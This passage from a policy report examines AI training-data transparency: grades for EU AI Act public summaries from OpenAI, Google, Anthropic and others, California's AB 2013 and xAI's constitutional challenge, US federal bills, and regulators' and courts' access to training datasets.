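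An assessor answers up to 242 questions about a summary, such as whether the provider has named its crawler. Each answer earns one point, half a point or none, multiplied by a weight for the question's importance. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets out the weights, which range from 1 to 25, and the grading scale. The minimum score is 95% for an A+, 60% for a C+, 50% for a C and 40% for a D+, and anything below 25% is an F.

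The grades are informed judgements about documents, and several features of the method affect how much they mean:

- The assessors chose the weights themselves, and they count optional fields as if they were compulsory. A provider could lose marks without breaking the law.
- They assume that a statement is correct unless the summary contradicts itself or contrary evidence emerges. They cannot compare it with the training data.
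- In the published assessment, one person scored each summary and another checked the scores, so there were no two independent sets of marks to compare.
- Sections that do not apply are left out of the score. Bria AI said it trained its image model only on licensed data, about which the template requires little, and its summary earned an A for usefulness.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), which assesses a summary for an earlier OpenAI model, shows how the scales work. The summary's section on public datasets scores zero for clarity but 82% for completeness, because OpenAI filled in most of the fields with general descriptions. It scores 100% for both consistency and correctness. Its overall transparency score is therefore 51%, but its usefulness score is only 8%. The usefulness scale is the better guide for anyone who wants to act on a summary.

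### From five summaries to 80

In January 2026, nearly six months after the duty took effect, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries to assess. Four were for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria 3.2, all from smaller developers. The fifth, a sparse file Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, followed the template's structure but did not claim to be the required summary. The researchers found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that the leading developers still had no summaries to assess.

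Most of the providers that published summaries did so as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in early August and judged that 20 models lacked one. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries. The assessors had graded 64 and were still working on the other 16. They judged that 46 models lacked a summary, including 14 of Google's and six of Anthropic's.

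The total of 80 is a poor measure of how well frontier developers comply. Twelve of the 16 ungraded summaries are Microsoft's, and several cover old models such as Phi-2, whose summaries were not due until 2027. Maynard, who compared the published summaries, argues that a list of filers mainly shows which developers recently released a new model or want to appear transparent.

The count of 46 missing summaries is preliminary, and some depend on how one reads the rules. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. The Lab accepts that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if it built Sol on Luna without significant changes. The count also includes four of IBM's Granite models, although IBM had a perfect score for data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can therefore disclose a lot about one model and still fail to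 publish the summary that EU law requires for another.

### Frontier developers and open models

The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives scores for each section of the 64 graded summaries. The last two columns of this table show how useful the assessors found the sections on public datasets and crawled data.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Public datasets | Crawled data |
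|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ (97%) | A+ (97%) | 100% | Not applicable |
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A (94%) | A+ (97%) | 100% | 100% |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A (90%) | A+ (97%) | 100% | Not applicable |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ (81%) | B+ (85%) | 100% | Not applicable |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B (75%) | C+ (73%) | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ (66%) | D+ (47%) | 7% | 24% |
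| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ (60%) | C (53%) | 0% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C (58%) | D+ (49%) | 44% | 24% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C (57%) | C (51%) | 0% | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C (54%) | C (58%) | 44% | 39% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C (53%) | D+ (48%) | 44% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ (43%) | D+ (41%) | 44% | 0% |

Part of this gap exists because some developers had less to describe. The Swiss AI Initiative used no user data or private datasets for Apertus, so it had no customers' conversations or confidential contracts to explain. A frontier developer with a dozen kinds of source can lose marks in more places. But the biggest gap is in public datasets, where secrecy is hardest to justify because anyone can download the data. NVIDIA is a large company with its own commercial reasons for secrecy, yet it got full marks for usefulness on both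 public datasets and crawled data.

The scores can also overrate frontier developers' summaries. GPT-6 Astra's summary scores 100% for usefulness on private datasets, although OpenAI names none of them and describes them only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

### Recurring faults

In August, the assessors found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. OpenAI lists categories for GPT-6 Astra, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the most relevant domains as public websites in the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but readers could not tell from Anthropic's summaries whether Reddit was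 among the sources.

Many providers name Common Crawl without stating which release they used. Common Crawl regularly publishes new releases, each with different pages, so a website owner who knew the release could check whether it included her pages. Without that information, she knows only that the provider used some part of an archive covering many years.

Google published one document for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. It lists eight models, including an image model and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and describes the later ones as based on Gemini 3 Pro. If Google trained these later models on additional data, the Commission's rules require a summary of those data for each model. The assessors evidently consider the family summary insufficient, because they list Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing even though Google names it there. Google also says it generated synthetic data with "the externally available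 Gemini 3 family of models", so readers cannot tell which models produced training data for which others. The document is dated July 2026, more than seven months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the EU.

OpenAI went further by applying its disclosures to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", even though it could not have known exactly what data it would use for models it had not yet trained.

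Vague wording is also common. The assessors object to Microsoft's statement that it "may" use certain methods to remove illegal content, because readers cannot tell whether Microsoft used them for the model in question. Google uses the same word for its filtering of violent and pornographic material. In August, Mistral had not named its crawler, so website owners could not block it by name. In its section on illegal content, xAI had not mentioned any measures against child sexual abuse material.

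Even finding the summaries took considerable effort. OpenAI linked its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act instead of from the models' own documentation. AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* proposes a central portal where the AI Office would host every summary. This would be cheap and would make missing summaries much easier to spot.

### The dispute over compliance

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the rules required. Mistral did not respond. Google and OpenAI's explanation was a weak excuse for models released after August 2025, because the Commission had published the template and instructions for each field before the duty took effect. OpenAI now says on its help page that it publishes summaries "in accordance with our obligations" under Article 53(1)(d).

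The assessors do not think such summaries are enough. They accuse most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of real compliance, and regard low-scoring summaries as potentially in breach of the Act. They invited four smaller developers to discuss the January results. Only the Swiss AI Initiative had replied by the time they wrote the paper, and it accepted the criticisms and promised to address them in its next summary.

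Describing the kinds of site crawled does not satisfy the Commission's instructions for summarising the top domains. Its notice asks for the summary "in a summarised narrative form", which providers could read as allowing such a description. But a footnote to the same sentence refers to a list of domain names, the template gives "example.com" as an example, and the Commission suggests supplying the list as a downloadable file.

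The AI Office has to decide how strictly to apply them. The Lab, citing Euractiv, says the Office is investigating compliance with the summary duty. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office also sent providers its first formal requests for information in August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the questions covered copyright as well as security. The Commission has said it will revise the template if experience shows a need. The assessors want it to add more structured questions and a guide to the answer expected in each field, which would leave less room for vague descriptions.

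### What a researcher can learn about GPT-6 Astra

A researcher cannot tell from OpenAI's summary whether GPT-6 Astra's score on a public programming test is inflated, or whether OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the training data, though the summary contains some clues.

| Subject | What the researcher can learn | What the researcher cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | OpenAI used web pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, and collected some data as late as August 2026 | Whether a particular test was online when OpenAI collected the page |
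| Public datasets | They include Common Crawl, source code and scientific material | Which versions of Common Crawl, and which code or scientific datasets |
| User data | People's use of ChatGPT and Codex may have supplied training data | Whether anyone had pasted the test into either product |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models generated some of the data | Whether any of it reworded the test questions |
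| Removal of tests | Nothing | Whether OpenAI searched for test questions, how, and what it found |
| Safety filtering | OpenAI applied some | What it treated as hazardous, how much it removed and how much it missed |

The collection dates would be the most useful clue to whether a model has memorised a test, because it cannot have memorised one that did not exist when its data was collected. But OpenAI says only that "some data" was collected no later than 6 August 2026, so other data may have been collected later. A cautious researcher would have to use questions written after the model's release on 3 September, and could not assume that they were new to later versions. The start date is also puzzling because it precedes OpenAI's founding in 2015. Someone else must have collected the oldest pages, but the only crawler OpenAI names is GPTBot.

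The list of large public datasets will probably never include a test. If a developer used 5 trillion tokens of public text datasets, only datasets with more than 150 billion tokens would count as large. A test with 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each would have 200,000 tokens, so the threshold would be 750,000 times its size.

The 3% rule does allow one check on whether the list is complete. OpenAI says it used public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but the only large one it names is Common Crawl, as a source of text. If no image dataset exceeded 3% of the total, OpenAI must have used at least 34, because 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. The same applies to audio and video. Either OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets of each kind, or it left out at least one that it should have named. Researchers cannot tell which, but the AI Office could ask OpenAI.

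The lack of information about filtering is due more to the template than to OpenAI. The Commission asks only about the removal of illegal content, so a provider could fully answer every compulsory question without mentioning a filter for weapons knowledge. The Commission also does not ask about train-test overlap. OpenAI could have given its overlap figures or the share of text its safety filter removed in the optional field for other information about data processing at the end of the template, but it wrote "N/A" there.

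## California's disclosure law, the court challenge to it and federal bills

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Its rules are looser than the EU's but apply to more companies. It became law in September 2024 and took effect on January 1, 2026. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block it three days before it took effect. The outcome could affect how much US states can require AI developers to disclose about any subject, including safety.

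### Who must disclose, and what

The law's main provision, *Civil Code section 3111* (Public.Law), requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before offering a generative AI system to Californians, whether free or paid, and again before each substantial modification. The requirement covers systems released since January 1, 2022.

According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), a developer is anyone who builds such a system for public use or substantially modifies one, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. Small companies and open-weight models get no general exemption. The law firm Goodwin, in its client briefing *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), advises companies that adapt other developers' models to check whether the law covers them.

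The law exempts systems that serve only security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal entity.

Everyone else must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers at least twelve topics. The law doesn't define "high-level". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words.

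| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand "human language and the world" |
| Number of data points, which may be a range | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
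| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Partners provide access to some data |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information (about groups of people, without identities) | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
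| When the data were collected | From about 2018, and continuing |
| When the developer first used the datasets | 2021 |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes |

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a state Assembly committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts would have to decide how many violations a missing summary counts as. As of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

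### What the developers published

OpenAI's answer on dates shows how much latitude the law gives developers. The law requires them to say when the data were collected, but OpenAI gives the year it started collecting. Its European summary for GPT-6 Astra lists web pages from as early as 2013. OpenAI also says it first used its datasets in 2021, although it released GPT-3 in 2020. It may have counted only the systems the law covers.

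Anthropic's disclosure is longer. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, calls it possibly the best among its peers but argues that it still falls short of the law:

- Anthropic says it trains Claude on "billions of tokens". Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, so the true figure is probably thousands of times higher than a reader would assume.
- For collection dates, it refers readers to each model's system card, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7.
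- It gives no dates for when it first used its datasets.
- It says the data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which would be true of any dataset.
- It doesn't mention the books that Anthropic bought and scanned or the pirated collections that came to light in court.

The complaint about scanned books is less certain than the others, since Anthropic might count them as data from commercial suppliers. An AI detector also classified Anthropic's whole document as machine-written, though that alone doesn't make it inaccurate. Johnston then gave Claude the text of the law and asked it for a vague policy for an imaginary company. Some phrases in the results were nearly identical to Anthropic's. If a model can produce much the same document without any company's records, readers learn little about Anthropic's data from the one it published.

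xAI published its disclosure on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued. It names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company describes the disclosure as a precaution that reveals no trade secrets, and says California may well find it insufficient.

Many smaller developers had been waiting to see what the leading companies would do, and Goodwin expects them to follow these early examples.

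### What scientists and regulators can do with the summaries

AB 2013 calls for some useful facts that the European template leaves out. The date a developer first used each dataset would help scientists work out which models could have learned from it, and information about owners and licences would help anyone trying to assemble similar data. But the European template has separate fields and fixed size bands, while California lets developers answer in a few paragraphs covering every model they have released. OpenAI's page, for example, doesn't distinguish between its models, so scientists can't use it to compare them.

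The twelve topics do not include train-test overlap or hazardous material, although a developer that filtered its data for safety could mention the filtering under cleaning. Johnston criticises the law for requiring dates but not covering biological weapons information, child sexual abuse material or benchmark questions.

The summaries might be more useful to a regulator than to a scientist, because the attorney general could prosecute a company that publishes a false statement. This works only if the statement is specific enough to be false, and "may include personal information" is true whether the data contain millions of medical records or none. Preparing a precise answer could also force a company to investigate its own data and keep a record of its findings, which a regulator could later demand.

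### The lawsuit

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case went on. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force in the meantime, and the lower court has paused its own proceedings. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional could be years away.

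#### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment prohibits the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are valuable because rivals don't know them. For example, it says every developer might think of using court websites for legal data, but one that also used less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia, could train a better model. A rival that learned of the source could copy the idea. xAI says it protects this information with confidentiality agreements and gives employees access only to the data they need, for as long as they need it.

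xAI says the law takes this property in two ways. Forced publication destroys the owner's right to exclude others, which is the essence of a trade secret. It also upsets the expectations on which the company invested. Sokhansanj thinks the law's reach back to 2022 could help xAI here, because developers assembled some of the data before they knew they would have to describe it.

Bernal accepted that dataset details could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). But he found xAI's claim too general because the company had not identified any particular dataset or process that the law would make it reveal. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, he also noted that xAI could sue for compensation later if the state did take its property.

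The strength of xAI's claim depends on how much detail California demands. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without apparent harm. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that it would lose anything by doing the same. But summaries that vague are of little use to the public, and requiring more useful ones would strengthen xAI's claim. Unlike AB 2013, a later California law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, avoids part of this problem by letting companies redact trade secrets.

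#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply different tests to different kinds of speech, and most of the case depends on which one applies.

| Test | What California must show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
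| The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 Supreme Court case | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

xAI says its summary would not be commercial speech, which gets less protection, because it doesn't propose a sale. It also argues that the law discriminates by content and viewpoint. The company points to the exemptions and to legislative papers that describe the law as a way to identify and reduce bias in AI. As for the state's interest, xAI maintains that consumers care how well a model performs and that only competitors would benefit from technical details about data. On appeal, it argued that "consumer curiosity" does not justify the law, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports.

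California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people choose between models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares them to the ingredient list on a food packet. It argues that food companies would often prefer not to mention saturated fat, so a company's reluctance to disclose something cannot decide whether the law may require it. The brief adds that xAI's lawyer also compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets.

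Both sides rely on earlier Ninth Circuit cases. In 2024, the court ruled against a California law that made social media companies explain how they moderated content such as hate speech. xAI considers AB 2013 similar. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sees an important difference, because the earlier law made companies reveal opinions on disputed political subjects, whereas the size or source of a dataset is a fact. This argument is convincing for most of the twelve topics but a little weaker for the two that concern purpose, since a company that explains why it removed certain text may have to reveal what it considers offensive or biased.

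Bernal agreed with California that the summaries are probably commercial speech. According to extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found nothing political about wanting to know whether a model had learned from certain medical data. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. He thought further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers. xAI could therefore cite the vague summaries that developers have published as evidence against the law.

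#### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it requires. xAI complains that AB 2013 never defines "dataset" and that the law's list of topics is open-ended. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes one of xAI's examples, in which a developer can't tell whether to give its source as "the Internet" or to name the Library of Congress.

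Bernal thought the list of topics made the duty clear enough at this stage, and noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. He left some questions open, including whether "training" data and "development" data mean the same thing. xAI's example still shows a real weakness in the law, which is clear about which subjects to cover but not about how much to say. That uncertainty benefits developers that want to say little. The attorney general could reduce it by publishing examples of acceptable answers. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

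### What a ruling could mean for other laws

A broad victory for xAI could threaten laws on AI safety as well as training data. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require AI developers to disclose information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that strict scrutiny could put almost any disclosure law at risk, in AI or elsewhere. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies better grounds to sue, and each request for an injunction could delay a law while models continue to improve. The *Zauderer* test would leave states much freer to require companies to disclose facts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a similarly relaxed standard, on the grounds that accurate information helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens.

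A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage in other states, which could copy SB 53's redactions or define their terms more carefully.

The Ninth Circuit could also reach a mixed result, treating AB 2013's factual questions differently from those about purpose. On November 9, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

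### What nutrition labels suggest

Even if California wins in court, Shen and colleagues identify two further problems that could keep its law from achieving much. The first, the "enforcement gap," is that a law can require companies to disclose information without anyone making sure it is accurate. The second, the "impact gap," is that publishing information may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

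US nutrition labels, which supporters of AI transparency often present as a model, illustrate the enforcement gap. In a 1994 sample, the labels on 48% of products gave the wrong vitamin A and C content, even though the labels had a standard format and a federal agency could check them.

The comparison is imperfect. Vitamins break down in storage and their levels vary between harvests, so a wrong figure doesn't necessarily mean that the manufacturer cheated. Other nutrients are easier to state correctly. But food inspectors have the easier job in the most important respect, because they can buy a carton of orange juice and measure the vitamin C. An inspector of training data can't do the same with a finished model and would need the developer's records.

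Even a court may struggle to establish whether a list of training data is complete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that, in a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge called this "rather fanciful". The publishers could challenge Meta's answer in front of a judge, an opportunity that someone reading an AB 2013 summary does not have.

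Disclosure may not change much by itself. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 18 transparency policies, which found that poor information and loopholes often made them ineffective or counterproductive. They also cite research showing that most people neither understand nor use the information companies must give them. Some critics argue that disclosure can even help large technology companies by creating an illusion of reform.

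In a more hopeful example from food labelling, many manufacturers changed their recipes after the US required them to list trans fats in 2006. A label can work this way even if few shoppers read it, because journalists, campaigners and rival companies do. But manufacturers had to list the amount in grams, and less was plainly better. An AI developer that has already said its data "may" include personal information gains no public credit by removing it. If California required developers to disclose the estimated share of their data that includes personal information, they would have more reason to reduce it, and a regulator would have a figure to check.

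### Federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed several national disclosure laws. They differ mainly in who would receive the information.

| Bill | What it would reveal | To whom | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | Whether a developer trained on a particular owner's copyrighted works | The copyright owner, through a subpoena | Reintroduced in the Senate in July 2025, with a House version in January 2026 |
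| CLEAR Act | The copyrighted works used to train a model | The US Copyright Office, which would publish the notices in a database | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Information about training data and other aspects of large models, under rules set by the Federal Trade Commission | The commission and the public | Introduced in the House in December 2023, and expired with that Congress |

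The TRAIN and CLEAR bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them.

The TRAIN Act would go beyond documentation. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work could ask a court clerk for a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works it had used or records identifying them. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the works unless it proved otherwise. This form of membership access would let an illustrator find out whether the developer had used her drawings, whereas an AB 2013 summary would at best give her a source and a date range to investigate.

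The presumption would also give developers a reason to answer, which AB 2013 largely lacks. It would do less to expose a developer that searched carelessly and reported finding nothing, because the owner would need other evidence to challenge that answer.

Scientists would gain little from the TRAIN Act, because it covers only the requester's own copyrighted works. Researchers who created a benchmark might be able to ask about their own test questions, if copyright protected them, but not about anyone else's. The CLEAR Act's public database would help researchers more, although a list of copyrighted works would not show how often a developer used each one or what the developer removed. The Foundation Model Transparency Act could have been the most useful for science, since the commission could have asked directly about train-test overlap. None of the three bills would give independent researchers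 access to the data itself.

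## Confidential access for regulators, auditors and researchers

Public summaries are vague partly because rivals and copyright holders can read them. A developer that discloses its data only to a regulator, a court or a few approved researchers has less reason to hold back. But everyone else must then rely on what those recipients report.

### Reporting datasets to a government

Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring developers and data vendors to disclose their pre-training and post-training datasets once spending on a model passes a set amount. A regulator would specify what to report, including each dataset's size, sources and composition, how the company filtered it, and any significant change in the company's practices. Companies would send reports through a secure digital platform.

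Hausenloy and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal of this kind. They expect it to help regulators check whether developers acquired their data legitimately, and they cite the allegation that NVIDIA scraped YouTube videos without permission. Reports from several companies would also show how quickly each was scaling up.

The proposal is unclear about who would receive the reports, naming a "third-party evaluator" in one passage and a "government auditor" in another. A government can punish a company that refuses to answer, whereas a private evaluator may depend on the company it evaluates for future work. The proposal is also unclear about whether developers would hand over the data or only describe it.

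Handing over all the text would be technically easy. Ten trillion tokens take up roughly 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A million hours of video might need 1,000 terabytes, which is manageable for a government. Security is a much bigger problem, because an archive of every frontier developer's data would hold private conversations and hazardous documents and attract spies and thieves. Hausenloy and colleagues propose strict security protocols. Leaving the data with the developer and sending inspectors to search it there would be safer, but the developer would control the computers and could show the inspectors an edited copy.

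They acknowledge that governments would need more technical expertise to use the reports. Their spending threshold would exempt small companies but also miss cheap models trained on hazardous biological data.

### Model registries

A model registry is an official list of models and the companies responsible for them. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models in 2023. China already requires providers to register AI services they offer to the public. In the EU, providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. They send these notices through EU SEND, a confidential platform.

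A list of models reveals little about training data, but it gives a regulator somewhere to file data reports and makes missing reports obvious. It could also record which existing models a developer used to build each new one, and so settle questions such as whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed its own public summary.

### The AI Act's technical documentation

The AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. *Annex XI* (Prighter) lists what the documentation must say about training, testing and validation data:

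- the type of data and where they came from
- how the provider cleaned and filtered them
- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics
- how the provider obtained and selected them
- how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases

Annex XI requires considerably more than the public summary does. The documentation should give the data's size as a number instead of a wide band, and should cover selection and filtering, so an official could learn whether OpenAI removed published virology papers from GPT-6 Astra's training data. It should also describe the test data, though Annex XI does not require developers to report how much of a test appeared in the training data.

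These details need only be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so providers have some room to be brief. The transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models includes a standard form. According to the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), companies that signed the code may have to adapt what they provide as technology changes, so that the AI Office can still do its job. Even detailed documentation is still the company's own account of its data.

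### Whether the AI Office can demand the data

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to request information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). No provision on general-purpose models names training datasets as something the Office can inspect, although the Act does name them for high-risk systems.

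| Provision | Applies to | What the authority can demand | Names training datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | General-purpose models | Technical documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | No |
| Article 92 | General-purpose models | Access to the model, including source code | No |
| Article 74(12) | High-risk AI systems | Full access to documentation and datasets | Yes |

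*Article 91* (European Commission) probably gives the Commission access to some of the training data. It lets the Commission request the technical documentation "or any additional information" necessary to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act, and it doesn't limit this information to written descriptions. If the Office suspected that a public summary left out a large dataset, it could reasonably ask for a list of the training files, and perhaps for samples of them.

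A provider could reply that lawmakers deliberately left access to datasets out of Article 91. *Article 74* (European Commission) gives national authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, but Article 91 has no such wording. Information requested under Article 91 must also be necessary for assessing compliance, and the Act sets few rules on what a general-purpose model's data may contain. The Act doesn't prohibit training on test questions, so the Office would struggle to justify demanding the whole dataset to measure train-test overlap. The Office would have a better case for requesting data on hazardous biology, because providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce such risks.

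*Article 92* (European Commission) is less likely to give the Office access to training data. It lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Commission may then request access to the "model" through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out the detailed rules, adds model weights, hosting infrastructure and internal access to the list, but not training data.

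The regulation could be read more broadly. It says access may include every level granted to the provider's employees, some of whom can presumably open the training data. It also requires access to all the "elements" of the model needed for an evaluation, and Annex XI uses the same word for a list that includes information about data. But these rules cover access to a model, and a dataset is not obviously part of a model once training is over. The EU's courts would probably have to settle any dispute over this.

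*Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the AI Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the AI systems it supervises, which include systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. If a frontier developer sold a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, the Office could use Article 74 to demand the datasets used to develop it. It is unclear whether those datasets include the underlying model's pre-training data.

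The Commission's procedure for evaluations would also work well for inspecting data. The Commission can appoint independent experts, and when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider may object to an expert, but the Commission decides. It can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. An inspector searching for hazardous papers would need the same protection, since a developer that saw the searches could remove just those papers before the next inspection. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the regulation has no procedure for publishing their findings.

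### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, two days later and also reported that the requests had gone out that week. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), published on 1 September, probably describes the same requests.

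The Commission sent two sets of questions. One went to some developers of the "most advanced" models and covered security, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

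More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Virkkunen, these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The requests therefore mainly concerned whether companies had complied with the duty to describe their training data. No published account mentions a request for a dataset.

Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely but not for ignoring it. Euractiv describes a similar process here: if a company didn't reply, the Commission would send another request and could then impose a fine.

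Later questions had even less to do with training data. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after attacks by AI systems. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described further questions to both companies about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' changes to their safety practices.

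The Office may not want to use its strongest powers often. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in its first months will affect how seriously providers take the code of practice. Staffing also limits the Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the new powers took effect, that only 40 of the Office's staff worked on AI safety. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

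### Inspection in copyright lawsuits

Courts have so far given outsiders closer access to frontier developers' training data than regulators are known to have obtained. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial. Judges usually protect trade secrets by limiting who may see the evidence and what they may do with it.

In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers and experts for a group of authors inspect training data at its San Francisco office. They had to use a secured computer with no internet connection, could not bring phones or recording devices, and could take notes but not copy the data. These rules make leaks unlikely but make large searches slow. Experts can run only the software on that machine and cannot take the data elsewhere to try a better method.

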